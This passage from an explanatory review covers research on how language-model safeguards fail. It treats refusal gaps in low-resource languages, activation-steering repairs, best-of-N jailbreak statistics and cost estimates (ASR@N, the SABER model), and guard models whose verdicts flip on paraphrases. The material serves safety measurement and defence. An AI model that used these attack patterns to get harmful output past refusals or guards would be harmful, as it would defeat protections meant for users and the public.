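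To measure whether the models recognised harm, Aziz and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts in the ten high-resource languages. They call this difference a harmfulness direction and score each prompt by how far its activations lie along it. The scores separated harmful from harmless prompts in all 23 languages, mostly with an AUC above 0.85, even where the models answered most of the harmful prompts. They used no low-resource prompts to compute the direction, so the models must represent harm in a partly similar way across languages.

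However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores on average, as in the invented example. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, refusals rose, and low-resource languages needed a larger boost to reach their highest refusal rate. This supports their explanation that the models often register the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its conclusion, which is that a complete lack of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures. Weak recognition of harm may still explain some of them.

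The choice of prompts is another reason for doubt. Many of the harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a public dataset, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. *False Sense of Security* used both collections, and its results suggest that a probe could partly be telling their styles apart. Aziz and colleagues also tried harmful prompts from other sources. Their best classifiers for Gemma reached 93% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) on MultiJail and 90% on an Indonesian benchmark, while Llama's reached 77% and 71%. But the harmless prompts still came from Alpaca. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that the internal representation of harm does degrade in lower-resource languages when the harmless prompts are harder to tell from harmful ones.

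A non-refusal does not always mean that the model gave harmful help, because the judge also counted garbled and irrelevant responses as non-refusals. Dahir found the same problem in Somali. In four of the six low-resource languages, the unmodified models scored between 23% and 35% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, where guessing would score about 25%. The way the researchers ran the test may have contributed to those scores, but the models may have failed to refuse some requests because they could not write a coherent response.

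### Strengthening the signal

If a model still recognises harm in prompts it fails to refuse, a developer might be able to restore refusals without retraining it. Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's activations for prompts in the high-resource languages, then calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. When the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the software strengthens the harmfulness signal while the model answers.

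Across the six languages, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The averages for each model were:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after | Remaining failures where the classifier had detected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8%, 62.7% | 13.5%, 20.2% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3%, 90.8% | 10.1%, 11.3% | 6% |
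| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5%, 48.0% | 5.9%, 6.5% | 50% |

The true refusal rates may be slightly lower than measured, because most of the judge's errors were answers it had counted as refusals. The judge agreed with human labels on 92.5% of 600 responses.

The last column shows that the remaining failures differ between models. For Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in nearly all of them, so better detection might help. For Qwen, the classifier had usually detected the harm and the software had strengthened the signal, but the model still didn't refuse. This happened with 52% of all harmful prompts in Amharic. Something after recognition must be preventing Qwen from refusing, possibly its poor command of the language.

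Without examples in the target language, the repair made Llama worse at selectively refusing harmful prompts, although Qwen and Gemma still improved. *HARC* (2026) instead retrains the model to link its harmfulness and refusal signals.

### Does one direction govern refusal in every language?

The repair assumes that a signal learned from high-resource languages also works in others. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced the idea of a single direction for refusal and studied it mainly in English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* and found that a direction taken from any language in which a model refuses reliably could influence refusal in the others.

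Unlike Aziz and colleagues, they attribute the remaining failures to poor recognition of harm, arguing that models separate harmful and harmless prompts less clearly outside English. However, their measure of separation fits this explanation only loosely. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.32 in Yoruba, where it complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts, and only 0.22 in German, where it complied with 3.5%. The researchers think the Yoruba score is misleadingly high because the harmful prompts were tightly clustered, though not well separated from the harmless ones.

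Ivanova (2026) points out in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language of the 14. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested them on Qwen2.5-14B. For comparison with the separation scores in this table, English scored 0.356.

| Language | Complied with harmful prompts | Complied after the English refusal signal was strengthened | Separation score |
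|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 0.065 |

The English signal roughly halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik, but the model still complied with more than 40% of the harmful prompts. Signals taken from Bashkir and Tajik themselves had no reliable effect in any of the languages tested, including their own. Ivanova concludes that universality is "graded rather than binary".

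The poor results for Bashkir may partly depend on the layer Ivanova used for the comparison, since Bashkir's refusal signal most resembled the English one in later layers. The study also covers only one model. Ivanova checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which gives the least confidence in the Bashkir translations.

These results don't directly contradict the June study. The weak separation in Bashkir and Tajik suggests poor recognition of harm, while the high AUCs for Swahili and the other low-resource languages suggest that harm is often still recognised in those languages. The measures also differ, and two groups of scores can overlap considerably while still being mostly in the right order.

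A single direction may be too simple to describe refusal, even within one language. Joad and colleagues found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as those that cite safety and those that cite the model's limited abilities. Yet strengthening any of these directions had a similar effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

### Sarvam-30B

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, examine what happens between recognition of harm and refusal in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and major Indian languages. They tested it in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They paired each of 100 malicious prompts with a similar harmless one, which makes a difference in style less likely to be mistaken for recognition of harm.

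In the middle layers, the harmfulness directions were nearly the same in all six languages. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. But the signal was considerably stronger in English. Harmful prompts similarly scored higher in high-resource languages in the June study.

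The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was largest in the final layers and almost unrelated to the harmfulness direction, with a similarity of at most 0.10 at any layer. These results are correlational, so Kompella and Mahajan ran a causal test on prompts from the Indian languages. They strengthened the harmfulness signal at every step while the model wrote its answer. This turned 65% of the harmful answers into refusals, compared with about 13% for a random signal of the same strength. The model refused only 4% of the harmless prompts under the same treatment. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 65% runs from 50% to 78%.

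Strengthening the signal only once, before the model began to answer, produced a change that faded within about two layers and never reached the output. In this model, refusal seems to build up as the answer develops, so recognising harm in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse.

Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised components, called experts. In a middle layer, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm were the same in English as in each Indian language. By the final layer, no more than two were the same. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this could explain why refusal fails in one language and not another, but they didn't test it causally. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated model. Their finding that refusal builds up during the answer comes from Sarvam-30B alone.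 That model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the reasoning is mostly in English even when the prompt is in an Indian language.

### From open models to closed products

Companies can take these measurements on their own closed models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. Such a probe can trigger a safeguard even if the model would have answered, so a harmful answer may not reach the user. But probes can be brittle too, and those trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

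Outsiders can't tell whether the failures seen in open models also occur in closed products. Aziz and colleagues studied fairly small models without a product's filters, and they warn that frontier models may work differently. Some closed models may also have little of this problem. In the MultiJail comparison described earlier, GPT-5.2 and two Claude models had almost no gap between high- and low-resource languages.

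Results for translations may not apply to other variants. In *Latent Undertow*, a typo sharply changed the activations at the altered token, but the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. This brief change seems quite different from the lower scores across whole languages. For edits that split a word into different tokens, as "head phones" would, the study didn't measure the change at the edited word. Ten tokens after a missing space, the change was slightly smaller than after an ordinary typo. A space at the end of the chat template might not affect recognition of harm at all, since its clearest effect was on the first token of the answer.

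## The statistics and cost of repeated attempts

People outside a company can't measure its model's activations, but they can keep sending it requests. A tester who would almost certainly miss a rare failure in one attempt can find it within a few hundred. The number of attempts needed depends on the average failure rate and on how unevenly failures are spread across requests.

### Asking the same question many times

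Suppose the shop's assistant makes its false refund promise with probability p whenever a customer asks, and no answer affects the next. The chance of a right answer is 1 − p, so the chance of N right answers in a row is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one false promise in N attempts is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 1% chance (p) of producing the false promise, 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of producing it at least once, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). With 299 attempts, the chance rises to 95%.

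If each attempt has probability p of producing the failure, the average wait for the first failure is 1/p attempts. Call this average W. The customer always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it produces no failure and they start again. So W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p, or 100 attempts at a failure rate of 1%. Half of customers who kept trying would need no more than 69 attempts. The average is higher because a few customers wait much longer. Mindgard's remark that repeated attempts can eventually produce prohibited images is true of any failure rate above zero.

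Nguyen and colleagues also tested this on Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. None of their 50 harmful requests drew a harmful answer when sent once, but when they sent each request 100 times unchanged, a judge model found at least one harmful answer for half of them. Stronger models can do much better. In the paraphrase experiments described earlier, GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to only 3% of requests when the researchers resent each one 100 times, though those experiments used different requests and a different judge.

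### When some requests fail more often than others

A test normally covers many requests, and ASR@N is the share of them that fail at least once in N attempts. If every request had the same failure rate, ASR@N would follow the formula above. Real rates differ, and applying the formula to their average overstates ASR@N. For example, if one request fails 18% of the time and another never fails, ASR@100 is 50%, because only the first can fail. Applying the formula to their average rate of 9% would give nearly 100%.

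*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) attributes this error to Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions. As the per-attempt failure rate p rises, the chance of at least one failure climbs steeply and then flattens. Once a request is almost certain to fail at least once, a higher rate adds little to that chance, so it can't offset the requests that rarely fail. Using the average rate can therefore overstate ASR@N but never understate it.

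The share of single attempts that a safeguard stops is a poor guide to how well it withstands repeated attempts. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a safeguard that stopped 99.8% of single attempts still failed on 12 of 100 requests over 100 attempts, while one that stopped only 95.6% failed on 10.

### The SABER model

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) reported in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that safeguards fail for a growing share of requests as the number of varied attempts increases. The growth roughly follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of requests for which safeguards still hold by the same factor. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Their model, SABER, assumes that each request has its own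 fixed failure rate p and that these rates follow a Beta distribution.

The Beta distribution covers values from 0 to 1, and two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape. Its density at p is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1), and its average is α/(α+β). When α is below 1, many requests have rates close to zero. A larger β makes high rates rarer.

A request with rate p withstands N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of all requests that hold. The averaging is easy, because multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + N − 1. The result has the form of another Beta density, and the ratio of the two normalising constants gives the share exactly:

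Share that withstands N attempts = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractional numbers. For large N, the second fraction is close to N^(−α), so:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

In one simulation, Feng and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 4, which makes the average failure rate 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. The constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69, and 100^(−0.4) is about 0.158. Their product, 0.27, is the approximate share of requests that have not failed after 100 attempts, so about 73% fail at least once. The exact formula gives 74%. The table uses the exact formula and compares the results with those for a set of requests that all have the 9.1% rate.

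| Attempts per request | ASR@N if every request has the same rate | ASR@N if rates vary, with α = 0.4 and β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 96% |

These two sets can't be distinguished from a single attempt per request. In the set with varying rates, about 15% of the requests fail more than one time in five, so ASR@N rises quickly at first. But about 30% fail less than one time in 100, and 12% less than one time in 1,000, so the last requests take a very large number of attempts to fail. The approximation is reliable only for large N. At 10 attempts it gives 33% instead of 41%, and at one attempt it gives a negative number.

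The middle column also applies when 100 customers each ask the shop a question picked at random from the whole set. Feng and colleagues show that only the average failure rate matters in that case, so at least one customer is almost sure to get a bad answer. One customer who asks a single randomly chosen question 100 times has a 74% chance of getting at least one bad answer. A company worried about accidental failures can therefore use the average rate, but one worried about a determined individual needs to know how the rate varies from question to question.

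The exponent α determines how quickly the number of requests that have not yet produced a failure shrinks as attempts increase. At α = 0.4, each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of them, since 10^(−0.4) is about 0.4. A smaller α means the failure rate grows more slowly. One passage in the paper states the reverse, although the paper's formulas are correct.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

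To use the model, a tester sends each request n times, counts the failures, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The tester could put both numbers into the formula, but Feng and colleagues usually got better results by starting from the measured ASR@n:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

This is their anchored estimator. It comes from dividing the large-N formula for N attempts by the one for n attempts, which cancels the constant and any error in β. In the example above, 26% of requests have still not succeeded after 100 attempts. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies that share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4, which leaves 10.5% and predicts an ASR@1,000 of 89.5%.

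The researchers tested the estimator on 159 harmful requests, using three automated ways of varying them, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. For each of the twelve combinations, they recorded 10,000 attempts per request and predicted ASR@1,000 from a random sample of 100. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that treats each request's observed failure rate as its true rate. The simpler method does badly because it predicts that a request with no failures in 100 attempts will never fail, when even a request that fails one time in 1,000 has a 90% chance of producing no failures in 100 attempts.

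The paper's introduction gives the error as 1.25 points, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision and the results both give 1.66, which matches the average of the twelve listed errors. The error was smaller when nearly all requests failed within 1,000 attempts, averaging about 0.8 points in the six combinations where more than 97% did and 2.5 in the other six. The largest error was 6 points. Feng and colleagues found that the estimator predicts too few failures more often than too many, which is the worse direction for a safety test.

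The same statistical model can estimate how many attempts it takes to reach a given ASR. In three examples with a target of 95%, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts per request; the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Microsoft's *SABER*, a public software package, does both calculations. The fitted α and β describe only the requests, model, judge and method of variation in the test, so a company can't reuse them for a different product.

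### Where the model fits badly

A single Beta distribution doesn't suit every set of requests. It passed Feng and colleagues' checks for nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, the fit was borderline or too many requests had failure rates close to 0 or 1, a pattern they call "bimodal" (having two peaks). Feng and colleagues argue that the predictions stayed competitive in these cases. But the errors for these three averaged about 2.9 points, compared with 1.2 for the rest, and included the largest error, 6 points.

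Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, allow for several peaks by combining up to four Beta distributions. They tested this on maths and science questions, not on safety. Using 5 attempts per question, they predicted two measures of performance over 60 attempts. Their average errors were 1.4 to 6.6 points, depending on the set of questions, compared with 13 to 15 points for the simpler method. The largest gain came on 3,600 science questions, where their selection rule always resulted in a single Beta distribution, so the extra peaks can't explain that gain. With only 30 questions and 5 attempts at each, their 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide.

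Some requests may never fail, for example because a filter always blocks them. A Beta distribution rules this out and implies that ASR@N eventually reaches 100%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fixed share of requests has a failure rate of exactly zero. If a fifth of the requests never fail, ASR@N levels off at 80%. A test of 100 attempts can't easily distinguish a request that never fails from one that fails once in 10,000 attempts.

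In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. Biroli sent 400 harmful requests to small open models, with up to 10,000 varied attempts per request. The exponent, which should settle at α under SABER, rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. At an exponent of 2, a tenfold increase in attempts reduces the number of requests that have never succeeded by 99%.

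Some of that rise is compatible with SABER. In the example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the exact formula has an effective exponent of about 0.14 at two attempts and 0.39 at 100. It then stays near 0.4, whereas Biroli's exponent kept climbing, which is the evidence against SABER. Biroli's alternative assumes that the logarithms of the failure rates follow a bell curve, which implies fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution does. If that is right, SABER will tend to underestimate ASR@N at large N, the bias Feng and colleagues reported.

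The choice between the two models matters less in practice than the dispute suggests. Biroli fitted both on up to 100 attempts and compared their predictions out to 10,000. Biroli's model was typically off by a factor of 1.2 in the share of requests still holding, while the Beta model was off by a factor of 1.7 for one Qwen model and 1.9 for another. For the first Qwen model, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, by which point fewer than one request in 1,000 still held. Errors of this size in such a small share barely affect ASR@N. Most of Biroli's attempts added random noise to the model's internal numbers, which a chatbot user can't do, but a check with character changes gave a similar pattern.

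*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that under some conditions success grows exponentially with the number of attempts instead of following a power law. Biroli thinks a small set of test requests can create this impression. Once only the hardest request is left, the curve is (1 − p)^N for that request, which falls exponentially. In Biroli's data, the change to an exponential curve came later when the set of requests was larger, as this explanation predicts. But these data come from a different experiment, so they don't settle what caused the earlier result.

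### Resending and rewording

The formulas so far use a single failure rate for each request, but the rate may also depend on the wording. Suppose half of all wordings of the refund question produce the false promise 20% of the time and the other half never do. A customer who picks one wording at random and sends it ten times has a 45% chance of seeing the false promise. A customer who sends ten randomly chosen wordings once each has a 65% chance. The average failure rate is 10% for both, but the first customer has a 50% chance of picking a wording that never produces the false promise, however many times it is sent.

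If the wording made no difference and every version failed 10% of the time, both customers would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one failure in ten attempts. The gap between their results therefore measures brittleness, provided the tester uses the same number of attempts for each. Biroli's model separates rewording from repetition, with one number for fresh variants and another for repeated answers to each variant.

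Tironi and colleagues also apply their method to wordings, not just questions. They treat each prompt template as an item with its own success rate and estimate how widely those rates vary. Using 300 recorded answers from a general knowledge test, they estimated the distribution of scores across templates with an average error of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for a standard method that used the same answers. Their model ignores differences in question difficulty, and they tested accuracy, not refusals, but a company could use the same approach to check whether a few bad wordings cause most of its chatbot's failures.

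### When attempts are not independent

All of these models assume that once p is fixed, the attempts are independent. Hidden conditions can break that assumption. Suppose a filter is out of service one day in ten, and the assistant makes the false promise half the time on those days and never on others. The average failure rate is 5%. If 100 attempts were independent at that rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be 99%. But a tester who makes all 100 on the same day has only a 10% chance of seeing one, because on nine days out of ten no number of attempts will produce a failure.

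Attempts can also change how the system behaves later. *Fair ASR* (2026), by He, Wen and colleagues, notes that commercial services limit how many requests an account can send, and that repeated harmful requests may lead to warnings, restrictions or suspension. As described earlier, OpenAI can also refuse more requests from users it has flagged. Statistics from open models that researchers run on their own computers don't reflect these effects.

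If each attempt has a probability p of producing the failure and a probability q of getting the account closed, the chance of seeing the failure before the account closes is p/(p + q − pq). With p at 1% and q at 5%, that is about 17%, whereas someone with unlimited attempts would be certain to succeed eventually. The 5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the person doesn't use another account. But it shows that detecting repeated attempts can protect a product even if the model's failure rate stays the same.

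### The judge's mistakes accumulate too

A judge that wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as failures will make at least one such mistake for 63% of requests over 100 attempts. A model that never fails would then have a measured ASR@100 of 63%.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with unchanged requests, the measured failure rate depended heavily on how the answers were graded. All 50 requests failed at least once in 100 attempts according to a test that only looked for refusal phrases. The figure was 80% with a trained classifier, 50% with the judge model, and about 42% in one researcher's informal reading. Some of the extra "failures" were incoherent text containing words from the request. Biroli had people check 500 answers without seeing the automated labels. For one model, they agreed with only 14% of the failures flagged by the main judge, but 79% of those flagged by a stricter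 judge. Biroli's estimates of how fast failures accumulate may still be useful, but the absolute rates under the main judge are far too high.

Asking the same judge again doesn't fully solve the problem, because it may repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared two statistical models of repeated verdicts with human labels. The model that treated the verdicts as independent underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, while the one that allowed for correlation underestimated it in 26 of them.

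### At least one failure, or a failure every time

ASR@N counts a request if at least one of N attempts produces a failure. A stricter measure counts it only if every attempt does. The two measures can give very different results. If a request produces a failure 80% of the time, ten attempts almost always include a failure, but all ten produce one only 11% of the time.

The choice of measure depends on what a failure does. Dangerous instructions do harm the first time the chatbot gives them, so the relevant measure is the chance of at least one failure. An engineer looking for the cause of a fault would prefer a fault that appears every time. For the shop, the chance that 100 customers in a row get the right answer is the chance of no failure in 100 attempts, which is 37% at a 1% failure rate.

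Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) applied the stricter measure to tests of safeguards and found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts instead of one. They traced the fall to randomness in the judge rather than to models refusing when asked again. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, the rates stayed the same however many verdicts they required. At least some of their comparisons used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict could shift a rate by ten points.

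### Comparing like with like

ASR@N rises with N, so two results are comparable only if both used the same number of attempts. He et al. compared 11 ways of testing safeguards, giving each the same limit on calls to the model. On one model, one method led another by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls per request, but trailed it by 91.5% to 96.0% after 100. Nguyen et al. saw a method's 32-point lead become a 50-point deficit when they changed how many attempts each method had. They also changed how one method organised its attempts, so the number alone may not explain the reversal.

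The same applies to comparisons between wordings or languages. Suppose a request fails 5% of the time in every language. If a tester sends it once in English and once in each of ten other languages, the chance of a failure is 5% in English and 40% in at least one translation, so translation would appear to have caused the failure. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unmodified request as many attempts as the modified ones, which separates the effect of the change from the effect of trying more often. Reporting ASR at several values of N is better still, because it shows whether the ranking depends on the number of attempts.

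Methods that call the target model equally often can still differ in cost. Some of the methods in He and colleagues' study needed fewer calls to the target model because they first made many calls to a second model that prepared the prompts. The researchers therefore counted the two kinds of call separately.

### What it costs to find a failure

Someone outside the company needs 1/p attempts on average to find a failure, so the average time and cost are those of one attempt divided by p. For illustration, this table assumes that a person makes one attempt a minute by hand, while a program makes one a second, at one cent each, through an API (an interface that lets software send requests directly to the model).

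| Failure rate | Average attempts needed | Attempts for a 95% chance | Average time by hand | Average time by program | Average price by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 5 | 14 | 5 minutes | 5 seconds | 5 cents |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 299 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 minute 40 seconds | $1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 29,956 | 167 hours | 2 hours 47 minutes | $100 |

If one attempt in five produces the failure, anybody can find it by accident. At one in 100, a curious person might find it in an evening. At one in 10,000, hardly anyone would find it by hand, but a program could find it in an afternoon if the company didn't intervene.

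The table leaves out the work of recognising a failure. A person reads each answer as it arrives, but a program needs an automated judge. If that judge wrongly flags 1% of answers, 10,000 attempts will produce about 100 false alarms for every real failure, and someone has to review them.

Repeated attempts also differ in the skill they require. Resending a question takes none, rewording it takes only an ordinary command of the language, and using an API takes some programming. A skilled tester can also choose attempts with a higher p, which may reduce the effort more than sending them faster. He and colleagues report the average number of calls per request for eight methods, and the averages ranged from about 4 to 80, with a limit of 100. But programs made the attempts in all these studies, and the AI Security Institute's figures on effort, described earlier, come from experts. None of these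 results show how many times an ordinary user rewords a question before giving up. A company would need that number to estimate how many users will run into a given failure.

The company has a harder task than an outsider in one respect, because it is responsible for every wording, while the outsider needs only one that triggers the failure. A sentence with ten places where a user could choose among three equivalent words has 59,049 versions, before counting translations or changes in spacing. With a million relevant requests a day, even a failure rate of one in 100,000 means about ten failures daily.

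A model may give only safe answers in a small trial and still produce dangerous ones when it handles billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour and track how the highest probabilities grow as they add queries. This growth is regular enough for them to forecast failures at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested.

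Companies have other advantages. One good repair can cover many variants. They can also discourage people without bringing p down to zero, because cutting it from one in 100 to one in 10,000 means that finding a failure takes 100 times as many attempts on average. Companies can also see repeated attempts in their logs and study the model's internals.

That last advantage means rare failures can be measured with far fewer attempts. If a prompt fails once in 10,000 attempts, 500 ordinary attempts have a 95% chance of showing no failures, and measuring the rate would take tens of thousands. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that 500 samples can be enough to estimate a rate of that order. The researchers alter the model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then collect answers from this altered version. They weight each answer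 by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered one, and use the weighted results to estimate the original model's failure rate. But the method gives a rate for only one prompt at a time, so the company still has to decide which wordings to check.

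## Repair experiments: whether a fix covers unseen rewordings

A wording-level repair stops the reported prompt, while a meaning-level repair changes how the chatbot responds to the underlying request, so it also covers wordings that nobody has tried yet. At the online shop, staff could block the first customer's exact question about headphones bought 45 days ago, or get the assistant to apply the 30-day limit however a customer asks. Text normalisation falls in between, because it covers many changes of spacing but no new wording. The ChatGPT image fault came back after OpenAI's repair, which suggests that the fix was too narrow, although outsiders couldn't confirm this.

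A meaning-level repair also has to preserve correct answers to similar questions. A customer who bought headphones 25 days ago should get a refund, even though their question may differ from the faulty one by only a single number. If the assistant now refuses both customers, the repair works on the rewordings only because it makes the assistant refuse refunds too broadly.

### Incomplete patches in ordinary software

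Software companies have a similar problem with security patches. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero research team, reviewed 18 flaws disclosed in the first half of 2022 that attackers had exploited before a patch was available. At least nine were variants of flaws that companies had already patched. In two cases, one in Windows and one in the Chromium browser, the earlier patch had blocked the route used in the demonstration attack but left the underlying fault in place, so attackers reached it by another route. A patch for Apple's iOS checked a number against an upper limit but not a lower one.

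For 2022 as a whole, Google put the share of variants at over 40%, according to The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities*. The problem persisted in July 2025, when Microsoft released updates for its SharePoint servers with "more robust protections" than the updates for two closely related flaws, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. The counts include only flaws that attackers found and used, so they don't show that half of all patches are incomplete.

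Stone recommends finding the root cause of a flaw, searching for similar flaws elsewhere, and checking the patch against the root cause instead of the demonstration. Root causes are much harder to find in a language model, which has no faulty lines of code. Its developers mostly have to judge a repair by testing it on prompts they did not use to develop it.

### Guard models that change their verdict on a paraphrase

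The same test works for guard models, which are easier to study because they give a score instead of a written answer. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased chatbot responses and checked whether the guards' verdicts changed. They tested six open guard models, a larger and a smaller version each of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. Each guard scores a response's safety from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counts as safe. In one example, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41, so the guard classed the second refusal as unsafe.

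These were paraphrases of the chatbot's responses, not of users' prompts. The model can word its response differently each time it answers, so someone who resends the same prompt might get the same harmful answer in words that the guard lets through.

The main measure was the label flip rate, the share of items for which at least one paraphrase changes a guard model's verdict. Like ASR@N, it tends to rise with the number of attempts, in this case paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos calculated it separately for three groups, based on the score of the original response:

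| Original score | Label flip rate across the six guards |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 (confidently unsafe) | 36% to 75% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 (ambiguous) | 24% to 83% |
| 0.75 to 1 (confidently safe) | 0.06% to 0.8% |

High flip rates in the middle group are unsurprising, since those scores are close to the threshold. The rates in the confidently unsafe group are more worrying, because a flip there means a guard passed a rewording of something it had scored as clearly unsafe.

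The paper doesn't give the number of responses in each group. A rate of 0.06% requires more than 1,500 responses, so at least one guard's confidently safe group was large. The confidently unsafe groups may have been very small. The smaller ShieldGemma's rate of 53.12% matches 17 flips among 32 responses, and its rate after retraining, 3.03%, matches 1 in 33. Larger groups could produce the same percentages, but with 32 responses, the 95% confidence interval for the 53.12% rate would run from about 36% to 69%.

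A flip also doesn't show which verdict was wrong. If a guard scores nearly everything as safe, some of its rare unsafe verdicts may be mistakes caused by one odd wording, and a paraphrase that flips such a verdict corrects it.

Some of the paraphrases changed the meaning. Rewording "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access" raised one guard's score from 0.21 to 0.90, but the new sentence allows authorised people in, so a different score may be reasonable. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the meaning. On a separate set of sentence pairs with human ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning. Counting only its most confident acceptances raised this to 92%, but it missed more than nine in ten of the pairs that were close enough.

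Pinneri and Louizos also wrote and checked two sets of paraphrases by hand, one of refusals and one of agreement. These are better evidence of brittleness. The larger Llama Guard gave an average score of 0.96 to a refusal that only suggested moving on to another topic, but after at least one user prompt it scored that wording 0.98 lower than the standard refusal, a drop the average doesn't show.

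### Training for consistent verdicts

To repair the guards, Pinneri and Louizos trained them to give all the paraphrases of a response the same score. This needs no human labels. The guard scores each of the n paraphrases, the software picks one target score for the whole set, and training reduces the average distance from that target:

Loss = (1/n) · Σ |pᵢ − target|

Here pᵢ is the score of paraphrase i. The loss is zero when every paraphrase gets the target score.

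A poorly chosen target can teach the guard the wrong label. Suppose five paraphrases of a harmful response score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98. Their average is 0.506, so training towards the average would teach the guard to call all five safe. The researchers' "skew-aware" target avoids this by checking whether the scores have a long tail on one side. It converts each score p to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1, and then compares the distances between the quartiles.

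In this example the tail is on the safe side, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.20. The loss is about 0.35, almost all of it from the two high scores, which training will lower. If the tail were on the unsafe side, the target would be the 75th percentile. If the scores were roughly symmetrical, it would be the 40th, a slightly cautious choice.

The experiments confirmed the danger of using the average as the target. It often gave the lowest flip rates, but it did so by pushing scores so high that some guards no longer rated anything as confidently unsafe. Their accuracy on a separate test with human labels fell slightly. With the skew-aware target, accuracy rose for five of the six guards, including the larger Llama Guard, which went from 72.5% to 74.5%.

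The next table gives the results before and after training. The last two columns split the original responses at 0.5, the verdict threshold.

| Guard model | Average label flip rate | Flips among unsafe verdicts | Flips among safe verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 44.5%, 24.7% | 59.1%, 50.0% | 0.5%, 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 1B | 50.9%, 18.2% | 79.5%, 36.8% | 1.3%, 2.9% |
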